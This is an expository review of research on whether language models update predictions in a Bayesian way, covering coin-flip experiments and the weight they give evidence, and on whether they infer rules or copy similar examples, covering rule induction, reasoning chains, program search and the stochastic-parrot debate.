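In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) had models complete fifty wordings of a sentence such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on". They found sampled answers unreliable, so they read the probabilities of "heads" and "tails" directly from the model and rescaled them to add up to 1. For example, if a model gives "heads" a probability of 0.30 and "tails" 0.10, with the rest going to other words, the rescaled probability of heads is 0.75. They tested small open models, including Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and versions trained further to follow instructions.

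With no flips in the prompt, every model favoured heads, some of them strongly. Stating the coin's bias did little to change this. After a sentence such as "When I flip coins, they land on heads 20% of the time", the models without instruction training gave heads a probability of roughly 60–80%, whatever the stated figure. The instruction-trained versions did a little better, mainly when the figure was 0% or 100%.

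Showing the models actual flips worked better. Three flips brought Llama-3.1-8B noticeably closer to the intended bias, although a gap remained after a hundred. Size made no clear difference in Pythia, a family of models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, though the largest was mostly worse at using the flips.

The researchers then changed the coin halfway through a sequence. The first 50 flips had a 0.75 chance of heads and the next 50 a 0.25 chance. The ideal observer's rule for a fixed coin, which adds 1 to the count of heads or tails after each flip, didn't fit the models' predictions, but a version with fading counts did, in some cases almost perfectly. Before each new flip, it multiplies both counts by a number γ. If γ is 1, nothing fades. The researchers found the best γ for each model:

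| Model | γ without instruction training | γ with instruction training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Phi-2 | 0.88 | – |
| OLMoE (7B) | 0.33 | – |

These are large discounts. After many flips, the discounted counts of heads and tails add up to about 1/(1 − γ), and each new flip moves the predicted probability of heads a fraction 1 − γ of the way towards 1 for a head or 0 for a tail. That fraction is 12% for Llama-3.1-8B and 53% for its instruction-trained version. After 38 heads in 50 flips, an ideal observer gives heads a probability of 0.75, and one more tail lowers it to 0.74. Under the rule fitted to the instruction-trained Llama, a single tail would lower a prediction of 0.75 to 0.35.

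Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models broadly follow Bayesian updating and that most of their errors come from poor priors. Their own fit doesn't support the second conclusion very well. The fading rule discounts the prior along with the old flips. With a γ of 0.88, the prior has about three millionths of its original weight after a hundred flips, so any error that remains by then must have another cause.

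Forgetting old flips is sensible if the coin may change, as this one did, but it wastes evidence if the coin is fixed. With a γ of 0.88, predictions for a fixed 0.75 coin would keep varying with a standard deviation of about 0.11, compared with 0.04 for someone who had counted a hundred flips. But the fit doesn't prove that the models forget when the coin is steady. An observer who kept every flip until the coin seemed to change, and then started over, would also get a γ below 1 on this sequence.

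### One flip at a time

In a conversation, evidence usually arrives over several messages. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) gave seven instruction-trained models 100 coin flips, one per turn. The models were Llama 3 at 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 at 3, 7, 14 and 32 billion. After each flip, the model had to predict the next one by choosing option A or B, and the researchers recorded the probability it assigned to each letter.

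The researchers asked each question twice, with heads as option A and then as option B, and combined the results to cancel out any preference for one letter.

The predictions for coins with biases of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 moved apart as the flips accumulated, more clearly in the larger models. But the smaller models often stayed too close to 0.5, while the larger ones often went well past the ideal observer's prediction, towards 0 or 1. The smaller models could also give visibly different predictions when the same flips were given in a single prompt, which should make no difference.

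Some of the overshoot may come from asking the model to predict a flip. Someone predicting a coin that lands heads 75% of the time should say "heads" every time, which is right 75% of the time. Saying "heads" on a random three-quarters of the flips is right only 62.5% of the time. A model might therefore give the heads option a probability near 1 because heads is the better guess, even if it doesn't expect heads almost every time. Samanta and colleagues treat this probability as the model's estimate of the coin's bias, so their results don't separate the two interpretations.

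In another of their tasks, the models had to infer which of four types of film viewer had given a series of ratings. The larger models identified the type more accurately, but this did not reliably help them predict how the viewer would rate another film. The models could not have fully matched the ideal observer, because they received only each type's average rating for each film, while the ideal observer used the full distribution.

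### How much evidence a prediction is worth

All of these measurements concern the current prediction, which doesn't reveal how much evidence is behind it (its weight, in Keynes's sense). Adding new flips can reveal this, because they move a prediction further when it has less evidence behind it.

*Same Answer, Different Future* uses this to measure weight in language models. Li and colleagues put evidence about a coin in the prompt in one of several forms:

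- a record that lists every flip
- a summary that gives only the number of heads and tails
- a report of the probability of heads from a source with a stated record of accuracy
- an instruction to assume a particular probability

They then asked for the expected number of heads in the next hundred tosses, or for the probability that the next toss would be heads. An ideal observer gives equivalent answers to both. In a separate copy of the prompt, they inserted 16 new flips, either 4 or 12 of them heads, before the question.

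By varying the old and new evidence, they could fit the equation

*p* = *c* + *a*π + *S*κ,

where *p* is the model's answer after the new flips, π is the proportion of heads in the old evidence and κ is the proportion in the new flips. The slopes *a* and *S* measure how strongly the answer depends on each. The weight of the old evidence, in flips, is then

*w* = 16*a*/*S*.

For an ideal observer with a uniform prior and a record of 64 flips, *a* is 64/82 and *S* is 16/82, so *w* is 64. If a model's answers all moved only half as far as they should, both slopes would halve and *w* would still be 64. Therefore, *w* doesn't measure whether a model's answers are too close to the middle.

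The researchers applied this to nine open-weight models. They ran six on their own hardware and read the probabilities of the possible answers. For the three largest, they sampled repeatedly from an online service. The table shows how many flips the old evidence was worth when the correct answer was 64.

| Model | Record, expected heads in 100 | Summary, expected heads in 100 | Record, next toss | Summary, next toss |
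|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25 | 65 | 21 | 22 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40 | 56 | 32 | 13 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 46 | 52 | 21 | 13 |
| Gemma-3-27B | – | – | 24 | 13 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 28 | 37 | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

The models gave every record too little weight, and the largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest. The weight they gave the summaries varied much more. Qwen3.5-397B treated the same stated counts as worth 9 flips under one question and 25 under the other.

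Some of these figures average over quite different kinds of answer. When Qwen3-235B had a summary and 16 new flips, 74% of its answers about the next hundred tosses ignored the new flips and just repeated the proportion in the summary, while some of the others used them. Its weight of 100 therefore doesn't mean that it consistently treated the summary as slightly stronger evidence than it was.

The researchers also compared the two forms more directly, without using slopes. They took records and summaries of 64 flips that led to the same answer about the next toss, to within 0.02, and then added the same new flips to both. An ideal observer's answer is about 0.10 higher after 12 new heads than after 4. Qwen3-32B matched this closely, with differences of 0.096 for the record and 0.101 for the summary. In Gemma-3-27B, the differences were 0.15 and 0.24, so the new heads changed its answer more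 when they followed the summary. In Qwen3.8-27B, they were 0.11 and 0.04, so the new heads changed its answer less when they followed the summary. Five of the six locally run models responded differently to the two forms, though not all in the same direction.

The smaller models' predictions also depended little on how many flips a summary reported. When asked about the next hundred tosses, Llama-3.1-8B treated a summary of 8 flips as if it reported 71, and a summary of 64 flips as if it reported 52. These estimates are very uncertain, but the effect of an eightfold increase in evidence should still have been easy to see.

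### Llama and the reported probability

Llama-3.1-8B showed the largest difference between the two questions when a source reported the coin's probability of heads. The model kept to the reported figure when asked about the next hundred tosses, and the 16 new flips had no measurable effect. When the question was about the next toss, it revised its answer, giving the report as much weight as 54 flips.

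Neither response is close to what an ideal observer would do. Suppose a source that is right 95% of the time reports a 0.75 chance of heads, and only 4 of the next 16 flips are heads. If the report tells the observer nothing about the coin when the source is wrong, the probability that the source is right falls to about 1%, and the probability of heads on the next flip falls to 0.28. An observer who treated the report as 54 earlier flips would put the probability of heads at about 0.64, and one who never revised the reported figure would keep it at 0.75.

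Trust in the source explains only part of this resistance to new flips. When the prompt contained no earlier evidence about the coin, new flips changed Llama's answer about the next hundred tosses as little as if it had already seen 887 flips, but changed its prediction of the next flip as if it had seen only 14. The model seems to give fairly fixed answers to the question about a hundred tosses, whatever comes before it in the prompt.

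The layout of the flips also matters. After a record of 64 flips, the researchers wrote 16 more either on a new line or at the end of the same line. On a new line, these flips affected Llama's next-flip prediction with a slope of 0.36, compared with 0.20 for an ideal observer. At the end of the same line, the slope was zero. When the researchers instead wrote a hundred flips out in words, as Gupta and colleagues had, the same model's prediction depended far more on the last fifty than on the first fifty. No single γ can describe how the model weights recent flips, because the weighting changes with the format.

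### Holding a posterior or re-reading the record

An ideal observer can discard the flips and keep only the counts of heads and tails. Li and colleagues propose that the models instead look back at the text and form a new estimate each time a question arrives, without keeping counts, and that the weight of each estimate depends on what information they take from the text.

In one steering test, the researchers subtracted the average activations for records with 25% heads from those for records with 75% heads, then added the resulting vector once, at the end of a record of 16 flips. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, this shifted the next-flip prediction by about as much as a real difference between two records. After 16 more flips, at most 12% of the shift remained in Llama and at most 24% in Qwen, while more than 40% of the difference between real records remained in both models.

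The vector's whole effect remained when the researchers replaced the new flips with a passage of the same length about a town library, so the loss didn't come just from having more text after the vector. This fits the re-reading account, because the vector had changed the prediction without adding any flips for the model to re-read.

In Qwen3.8-27B, however, the shift lasted at least as well as the effect of a real record. Three-quarters of this model's layers carry a running state forward instead of looking back at every earlier token, which might explain the difference. But the researchers steered only one model with this design, and it also belongs to a newer generation, so they can't tell whether the design or the generation caused the difference.

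They also tried to increase the weight of a short record without changing the prediction. They added the average difference in activations between records of 64 flips and records of 8 to the activations for a short record. In Llama, the short record was still worth only 3 to 5 flips, compared with 17 for a long one. Copying the activations from the end of a long record into a short one didn't increase its weight either.

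The most direct test of whether Llama re-reads earlier flips blocked part of its attention. The researchers let the model process a record of 64 flips as usual, then prevented all positions after the record from attending to the first 48 flips. The record's influence on the prediction fell to 34% of its previous level, and its weight fell from about 14 flips to 4. Blocking the first 48 flips would have had little effect if the last 16 positions had held a running total, because the model had processed those positions with the first 48 in view.

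This is good evidence that one small model needs to refer back to the flips themselves, but it doesn't rule out a separate record of weight elsewhere in the network. Before running the larger local models, the researchers made seven predictions. Those about what determines weight held in five of six cases, but those about the exact pattern held in only three of the eight cases they could check. Results from the small models are therefore a poor guide to the details in larger ones.

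The difference between forms nearly disappears when a model can write out its reasoning. Qwen3-32B, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-122B then treated both records and summaries of 64 flips as worth 58 to 67 flips. Three proprietary models were also tested and had to reply with only a whole number. Gemini 4 Argon, with reasoning switched off, treated both forms as worth 58 to 64 flips, and Claude Opus 5.5 treated both as worth 66. Claude's reasoning can't be switched off, though, and it usually wrote some before answering. GPT-6 Sol, also with reasoning switched off, treated a record as worth 67 to 72 flips but a summary as worth only 39 to 49. The open models' failures therefore don't show what the strongest current models can do, but outsiders can't see how those models arrive at their answers.

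Re-reading also can't explain what models learn from finetuning, because they can no longer read the training examples. For future work, Li and colleagues suggest finetuning two models to make the same prediction, one on examples that resemble evidence and the other directly on the target probability. Adding new flips to the prompt would then show whether the first model had also stored how much evidence supports its prediction.

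### Structure that a model encodes but doesn't use

For hidden structures other than a coin's bias, a model may form a good internal representation from the prompt and still not use it. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) assigned an unrelated word to each square of a hidden grid. The prompt listed the words along a random walk through the grid. After enough steps, the activations of Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 models mirrored the grid, with neighbouring words closer together.

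The models could usually continue the walk with a valid word if they did so immediately. They struggled when the walk was in the user's message and a few formatting tokens separated it from their reply. The internal map was about equally accurate in both cases.

The researchers then added examples that paired each word with the one two squares below it, and asked the models for the partner of a new word. On a grid of sixteen words, the models answered correctly about 40% of the time. When the prompt listed each word's coordinates, some scored above 75%, so those models could learn the rule when they didn't have to rely on their own map. Lepori and colleagues call the map "largely inert". GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 models, which write out reasoning, did better when the hidden structure was a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. Those models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

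In *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026), Xu, Zhang and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion from a different task. They showed models descriptions paired with words, then asked for the word that fitted a new description, such as "moon" for "Earth's natural satellite". They identified a set of directions in the middle and later layers that carried information about the answer. They removed that part of the activations, or transplanted it from one prompt to another, and found that the models' predictions depended on it.

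These results can both be right. Models learned the concept of the moon in pretraining, so the prompt only has to select it, whereas the grid is defined only in the prompt. Models may be much better at using context to find a familiar concept than at using a structure they have just learned, as the triggering explanation would predict. A coin's bias is probably more like the moon than the grid, since coins and percentages are common in pretraining data.

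### Is it only "as if" Bayesian?

Gupta and colleagues claim only that language models' predictions may behave as if they were Bayesian, not that the models are explicitly Bayesian. The distinction matters because a much simpler process can produce almost the same predictions. After 75 heads in 100 flips, a model that repeats a randomly chosen earlier flip gives heads a probability of 0.75, while an ideal observer with a uniform prior gives 0.745. The two differ clearly only at the start. After a single head, the copying model gives heads a probability of 1, and the ideal observer gives 0.67.

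The copier even passes the test of weight if all the evidence is a list of flips. It is equally likely to repeat any flip, so 64 old flips affect its prediction exactly as much as 64 new ones. But it has no prior and no estimate of the bias that it could use for anything else.

The best reply is that an ideal observer specifies which answers are right, not how to compute them. If a process answered every question correctly, whatever the form of the evidence and whatever flips came next, it would be hard to say what it lacked by not having a posterior. On this view, a match on one curve is weak evidence because it is only one curve, and the remedy is to test more. The copier, for example, fails when the prompt contains a summary, because there are no flips to copy.

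I find this reply convincing as a way of settling the question, but it doesn't rescue the open models' direct answers.

Those answers change with the form of the evidence, the wording of the question and the position of a line break, none of which would affect a posterior.

Models do much better when they reason in writing, which also makes their calculations visible. In nearly all of the reasoning texts that Li and colleagues examined, the model was given a record or summary of earlier flips followed by new ones, and it added the old and new counts and calculated a single proportion. The models sometimes miscounted long records, which makes it possible to check whether their answers depended on the written count. In 183 of Qwen3.8-27B's texts, the written count implied a different answer from the true count, and in 179 of those the final answer matched the written count.

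## Finding a rule or following similar examples: tests that tell them apart

When a model counts heads and divides by the number of flips, it uses a procedure it had already learned. In other experiments, the model has to infer the procedure itself from a few inputs and outputs in the prompt. It could find the rule or adjust the most similar example, which is the interpolation that people often mean by pattern matching. Because the researchers write the rules and choose the examples, they can ask questions on which the two methods give different answers.

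### Applying a rule without stating it

In *MIRAGE*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) generated rules that turn one list of digits into another. One rule turns [A, B, C] into [B + C, B + C, C], so [3, 4, 7] becomes [11, 11, 7]. Other rules copy or swap entries, replace them with a constant, or multiply an entry and add a number. After seeing five examples, the model had to either state the rule or give the output for a new list. The scores are outdated because the models are from 2023 and 2024, but the method is still useful.

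| Model | Three digits, states the rule | Three digits, right output | Five digits, states the rule | Five digits, right output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 47% | 68% | 58% | 63% |
| GPT-4o | 41% | 68% | 35% | 58% |
| Claude 3.5 | 44% | 79% | 22% | 65% |

The usual test of induction requires only the next output, so it would have missed this gap. *Inductive or Deductive?* (2024) similarly argues that such tests may not separate finding a rule from applying it.

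The gap alone doesn't prove that the models used no rule. They could have used a wrong rule that gives the correct output for some lists, even though a stated rule has to be right for every list. For example, "Add 7 to B" gives the correct output for [3, 4, 7] and every other list that ends in 7.

Changing the prompt gives better evidence. When GPT-4o answered directly, it gave the right output 76% of the time and stated the right rule 46% of the time. When Li and colleagues told it to write the rule first and then apply it, it stated the right rule just as often, but its outputs were right only 56% of the time. That is still ten points above its accuracy in stating rules, probably mostly because some wrong rules happened to give the right output. Output accuracy fell by twenty points when the model had to use its own rule, so its direct answers must have relied on something else.

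The researchers also added the examples one at a time. In most cases the model gave the right output for a fixed test list before it could state the rule. Someone who answers by applying a rule would need to know the rule first, although a lucky guess can also give the right output before the model can state the rule.

### Near and far examples

To find out what the models relied on, Li and colleagues varied how closely the examples resembled the test list. Every entry in a near example was within 1 of the corresponding entry in the test list, while far examples had no entry that close. With five examples of five-digit lists, GPT-4o gave the right output 84% of the time when the examples were near, 66% when they were random and 49% when they were far. When the researchers presented the same kinds of rules as everyday word problems, the figures were 52%, 36% and 23%.

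A model that had found the rule would gain nothing from examples close to the test input. If anything, such examples should make the rule harder to find, because they are similar to each other and so give less information about the rule as a whole. But if the test input is [3, 4, 7], the example [3, 3, 7] → [10, 10, 7] greatly helps a model that only needs to adjust it slightly.

GPT-4o's success was also partly limited to nearby lists. After it had answered one test list correctly from near examples, it could answer more than 90% of the other lists within a distance of 1, but in one of the formats it could answer only about half of all possible lists.

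Still, these results don't fit a model that merely copies neighbouring examples. Even with far examples, GPT-4o got all five digits right about half the time, which is very unlikely to be luck, even though many of the rules leave some entries unchanged. In another test, the researchers altered one of three examples so that it broke the rule. A model that used only the nearest example would then lose about a third of its correct outputs. GPT-4o lost 77% and Claude 3.5 lost 66%, so they must have been comparing the examples with one another. They may have found rules that worked only in part of the range.

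The models also did best when the examples and the question had the same format. They transferred a rule between lists and Python functions, which look alike, better than between either of these and word problems. An abstract rule shouldn't depend on the format, though a model could also find the rule and then fail to translate it into another format.

### Choosing the simplest explanation

Examples often leave several explanations standing, and a good reasoner then has to choose between them. Sun and Saparov (2025), in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, tested this with a dataset called InAbHyD, which describes invented worlds with some of the facts missing. The model has to supply facts that would explain a set of observations. In one item, it learns the following:

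- Rompuses, sarpers and gergits are all dalpists.
- Amy is a rompus, Pamela is a sarper and Jerry is a dalpist.
- Amy, Pamela and Jerry are all rainy.

The intended explanation is that dalpists are rainy. A model could instead propose that rompuses are rainy, that sarpers are rainy and that Jerry is rainy. That answer explains every observation, so it counts towards "weak accuracy", but only the intended answer counts towards "strong accuracy".

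They also score how economical an explanation is:

quality = (average uses of each proposed hypothesis) / (average uses of each intended hypothesis)

A hypothesis is "used" each time it appears in the proof of an observation. "Dalpists are rainy" appears in three proofs. Each hypothesis in the longer explanation appears in one, so that explanation's quality is 1/3. Proposing both "dalpists are rainy" and "sarpers are rainy" scores 1/2, because the two hypotheses have three uses between them. An explanation that leaves an observation unexplained scores 0.

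As with the old bird names, the competing explanations fit the observations equally well, so any preference has to come from the prior. Sun and Saparov assume a prior that favours theories with fewer assumptions, even if they make bolder claims. "Dalpists are rainy", for example, also covers gergits, and nobody has observed one. Three people with graduate training seemed to share this preference. When they chose the best of three explanations, their majority choice matched the score 79% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice and 51% for a rule based on length.

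All the models scored above 80% in the simplest worlds with one missing fact. When several facts were missing, adding a level to the hierarchy of concepts cut most models' accuracy from above 80% to below 50%, though the average number of missing facts rose only from 3.0 to 3.5. The difficulty seems to come from how the facts fit together.

The tests included GPT-5.4, a 2026 model, and OpenAI's older o3, both of which did better than Llama 3 70B. On the simpler worlds, their weak accuracy could be nearly perfect, but their strong accuracy was clearly lower and fell faster as the worlds grew. They could account for the information they were given, but often made more assumptions than necessary.

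Some of the errors look like the result of word association. Models sometimes reversed a relation, writing "rompuses are dalpists" when the missing fact was that dalpists are rompuses. A model that relied only on the two words often occurring together would have no reason to prefer either version. Models also offered an observation as its own explanation. Accuracy hardly changed when the researchers replaced their stiff template sentences with more natural ones, so difficulty with the wording wasn't the main cause of the errors.

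Finetuning Qwen3-4B on similar items improved strong accuracy by 11% in the simplest worlds but by only 1.5% in the most complex ones.

### How written steps can make induction worse

*Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jin, Luo and colleagues, 2025) found that writing out long chains of thought, as models such as o3 do, can make models worse at finding a rule, though one would expect it to help. The models saw records of chess, poker, dice and blackjack games in which some rules were ordinary and others invented, and had to state the rules. In one invented rule, a chess piece moved in a straight line and then one square diagonally. GPT-4o judged whether each answer matched the actual rule.

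Most models stated more than 90% of the ordinary rules correctly. On one invented chess rule, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, which don't write long chains of thought, scored 55–65%, while the reasoning models scored below 25%. The other games showed similar gaps.

Model size could explain part of this difference, though probably not o3's poor results. The reasoning models included a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and Grok-3-Mini, and DeepSeek-V3 is far larger than the first two. Another problem is that GPT-4o judged all the answers, including its own. *MIRAGE* avoids the size problem by comparing GPT-4o with and without a prompt to reason step by step. The prompt lowered its share of correct outputs from 76% to 57%, while its share of correctly stated rules rose slightly, from 46% to 50%.

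Jin and colleagues explain the harm with a simple model of how errors build up. Let *y* be the right answer and *m*ₖ the model's belief after step *k*. Each step produces some evidence *g*ₖ, and the belief moves part of the way towards it:

*g*ₖ = αₖ(*y* − *m*ₖ₋₁) + εₖ

*m*ₖ = *m*ₖ₋₁ + γₖ*g*ₖ

The number αₖ measures how well the step addresses the real problem. It is 1 for a perfectly chosen question, 0 for an irrelevant one and negative for a misleading one. The term εₖ is random error in answering the question, and γₖ, between 0 and 1, is how far the belief moves. Writing *e*ₖ for the remaining error, *m*ₖ − *y*, gives

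*e*ₖ = (1 − γₖαₖ)*e*ₖ₋₁ + γₖεₖ.

With α = 1 and γ = 0.5, each step halves the old error and adds noise. With α = −0.5, each step multiplies the old error by 1.25.

The researchers conclude that the expected error first falls and then rises as the chain gets longer, so there is a best length. Independent random mistakes aren't enough to produce this fall and rise. If γ and the typical size of the noise stay the same and the steps are independent, each step multiplies the expected squared error by one constant and adds another. The expected squared error then only falls or only rises, either approaching a fixed level or growing without limit.

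The average squared error can fall and then rise if some chains start in the wrong direction and keep going. Suppose that 90% of chains have α = 1 throughout and 10% have α = −0.5 throughout, with γ = 0.5, no noise and a starting error of 1. The average squared error falls from 1 to 0.38 and then 0.30, but rises to 0.40 after the third step and 0.60 after the fourth. By then the chains with α = 1 have almost no error left, so the others account for nearly all of the average.

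The failures the researchers examined fit this version better than the random-noise version. In most settings, more than 80% of the errors came from working on a sensible question and getting it wrong. The largest group was what the researchers call math overuse, which means treating card suits or chess pieces as numbers and doing arithmetic with them. It made up 47% of DeepSeek-R1's errors in chess and 60% in dice. A model that treats suits as numbers at one step will probably make the same kind of mistake at the next. Stopping too early or too late accounted for less than 8% of the errors, so length was rarely the main problem.

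The reasoning models improved when the researchers structured their reasoning. The researchers gave them a template for listing the relevant objects, proposing rules and checking those rules against new cases. They also used worked examples to steer the models away from arithmetic, and a limit of 1,000 tokens to keep their reasoning short. Together, these measures raised accuracy on some invented rules in chess and dice by 20–40%, and the reasoning models then did better than the others in most games. So writing out steps isn't harmful in general, but a wrong early guess can throw off the later steps if the model doesn't test it.

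### Searching over programs

One way to test a guess is to write it as a program and run it. In *MIRAGE*, GPT-4o did best when it proposed five rules, checked each against the examples and revised the most successful one. This raised its share of correctly stated rules to 66%. *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (Singhal, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) compared this kind of search with gradient descent.

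Most of the tasks give each string of 100 digits a yes-or-no label. In the hardest parity task, the digits are ones and zeros, and the label depends on whether ten hidden positions contain an odd number of ones. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose the positions. Each random example rules out about half of the remaining wrong choices, so after 51 examples the chance that any wrong choice still fits is below 1%. The training set has 100 examples, which is more than enough for an ideal observer to identify the right positions.

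Gradient descent has trouble using that evidence because a partly correct guess does not lower the error. A guess that includes nine of the ten right positions agrees with the labels only half the time, the same as a guess that includes none. By contrast, even a rough estimate of a coin's bias lowers the error.

The researchers also prove that a simplified form of gradient descent needs at least about √*N*/2*ᵇ* examples, where *N* is the number of possible rules and *b* is the number of bits it can use for each piece of gradient information. For ten hidden positions, √*N* is about four million. But each extra bit halves the bound, so at 16 bits it is about sixty examples, up to a constant factor. The theorem can't explain by itself why ordinary training fails with 100 examples, so the experiments are stronger evidence.

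In the search method, a language model is given 100 labelled examples and proposes up to five Python programs. The researchers run the programs on another 100 examples and keep the one with the fewest errors, without giving the language model the results. If each proposal has a probability *p* of being good, at least one of *k* proposals is good with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*. With five proposals, that is 97% when *p* is 0.5 but only 5% when *p* is 0.01, so the method depends heavily on the quality of the language model's proposals.

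The table gives accuracy on new strings, where 50% is chance. "Tools" means that the model could run code while working on its answer.

| Method | Parity of ten hidden positions | Is the number prime? | Is it prime after adding 47? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best finetuned model | 50.7% | 58.9% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5-Thinking with tools, labels directly | 79.0% | 62.0% | 56.0% |
| GPT-5-Thinking with tools, trains a predictor | 49.2% | 55.5% | 49.7% |
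| GPT-5-Thinking without tools, proposes programs | 50.4% | 52.9% | 64.0% |
| GPT-5-Thinking with tools, proposes programs | 100% | 100% | 80.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with tools, proposes programs | 100% | 100% | 68.1% |

The finetuned models had at most 1.7 billion parameters, so comparing them with GPT-5-Thinking exaggerates the weakness of finetuning. The rows that use GPT-5-Thinking with tools are a fairer comparison. AIDE-ML, an automated system, used that model to build and train ordinary predictors, which stayed near chance on the parity task. The model found the rule when it proposed programs instead.

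More data wasn't enough for a small model trained from scratch either. With 100,000 examples of the parity task, a 75-million-parameter model got every training example right but only about half of the new ones, which is what memorisation would produce. In 2024, GPT-3.5 had learned parities through finetuning, but that task had only eight variables and included some much easier rows.

Longer test inputs separate the methods in the same way that far examples do. After training on strings of length 10, models fitted by gradient descent dropped towards chance accuracy as the test strings grew to length 100. A program that checks three particular positions works at any length, and the search kept perfect accuracy on that task.

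In *MIRAGE*, GPT-4 and its contemporaries could often apply a rule that they couldn't state. Singhal and colleagues also found the opposite in GPT-5-Thinking with tools. It could write a perfect program for the ten-position rule, but labelled only 79% of new strings correctly when asked for the labels directly. Without tools, it gained less from writing programs, and it detected palindromes more accurately by labelling strings directly. Most of the advantage of writing programs seems to have come from being able to run code while searching for the rule.

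It is harder to say how much of this success comes from recognising a familiar concept. In one run on prime numbers, GPT-5-Thinking tried last digits and digit sums, then remainders, and finally recognised primality and applied a standard test, which matched all the labels. Both models' scores dropped when 47 was added to the number before testing for primality, which makes the rule less familiar but hardly longer. Every method also stayed near chance on labels computed from SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles its input. A short program can produce those labels, but the examples contain no clues to it.

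The ten hidden positions are better evidence of induction. A model may already have learned about parity, but it could not have learned from earlier text which of the 17 trillion choices was right. It had to infer that from the examples, presumably by running code that solves for the positions much as one solves simultaneous equations.

### The dispute over stochastic parrots

Another kind of test uses cases where following the rule and following similar examples lead to different answers. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described fictional languages to models and asked them to write in those languages. The term "stochastic parrot" comes from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender and colleagues. Zimmerman and colleagues argue against a strong version of the idea, in which a model's behaviour depends only on surface syntax and on which symbols tend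 to follow or accompany which others.

The languages combined features that are rare in real languages with features that no known text contains. This is the study's main protection against memorisation, because following familiar word sequences often gives the wrong answer. The prompts also contained no sample sentences to copy. The researchers used GPT-4o, OLMo, a Llama model without instruction training, and a Qwen model with and without written reasoning. Each model produced 50 outputs for each rule, and most rules had three wordings.

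In the initial results, each rule had at least one model that clearly followed it, and most models followed most of the rules. Some translations matched a complicated answer key exactly. The researchers present this as an existence proof, acknowledging that the models often failed and that familiar phrasing still strongly influenced their output.

If the results hold up, they are good evidence against the strong parrot view, but they don't test induction. The models were given the rules in plain English and had to follow them. In *MIRAGE*, GPT-4o could manage without that half of the task. Zimmerman and colleagues concede that almost anything a model does counts as pattern matching if the patterns can be abstract enough. A defender of the weaker view could therefore accept every result and say that following unusual instructions is itself a learned pattern.

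The theory of step-by-step reasoning that Nadgir and colleagues published in October 2026 partly supports that defender's position. If the next token in a written solution depends only on the last *c* tokens, each solution is a path through a graph in which each point is a string of *c* tokens and each arrow adds one token. A model that has learned every arrow can follow paths that were not in its training data.

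There are far fewer arrows than paths. Nadgir and colleagues prove that, if the training solutions are random paths, the number needed to cover all but a fraction ε of the paths is at most the number of arrows divided by ε. In one of their experiments, small transformers learned more than 95% of the paths after training on about one in every hundred billion. Short solutions can also contain all the arrows used in much longer ones.

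So a model can solve new and longer problems by joining local transitions between tokens, which is close to what the strong parrot view describes. Success on new problems therefore doesn't by itself refute that view. The fictional languages are harder for the view to explain because they require sequences that are unlikely given familiar text, but a model that writes out its reasoning could still produce them through a series of ordinary steps.

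Real solutions seem to have some of this local structure. When Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B could attend only to the question and a stretch of recent text less than a tenth as long as the average solution, both kept at least 90% of their accuracy on school mathematics problems, at least 80% on harder mathematics and at least 65% on graduate-level science questions.

Local steps have a drawback similar to the compounding of errors in the game experiments. Nadgir and colleagues finetuned Qwen2.5-1.5B to solve equations such as −4(2*x* + 13) + 10 = −122. One version wrote down the current equation after every operation, while a second listed only the operations. The first was more accurate, and its steps were more often correct. But when the researchers inserted random operations such as "add 5 to both sides" with a probability of 20%, the first version got 333 answers right and the second got 473.

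The first version sometimes undid the extra operation, but more often it seems to have written down a wrong equation and continued from there. The second version's robustness is unimpressive, because models that never wrote down the equation were no more accurate than a model that answered without any steps. The second version's answers probably didn't depend much on what it had written.

One of their experiments bears more directly on the question of hidden rules. The researchers took paths through a simple graph and disguised them by swapping the symbols according to a fixed code that changed from one block of the sequence to the next. Because the underlying graph was still as simple, a learner that discovered the codes could have learned it from about as many examples as the undisguised paths required. The transformers needed many more, and the number grew with the size of the disguised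 graph, as it would if they had learned the same transition again in every block.

That is equivalent to storing a separate frequency for each wording of a coin flip. But these small transformers were trained from scratch and had no earlier text from which to learn the codes, whereas GPT-4 could already read the Python programs that disguised the coin flips.
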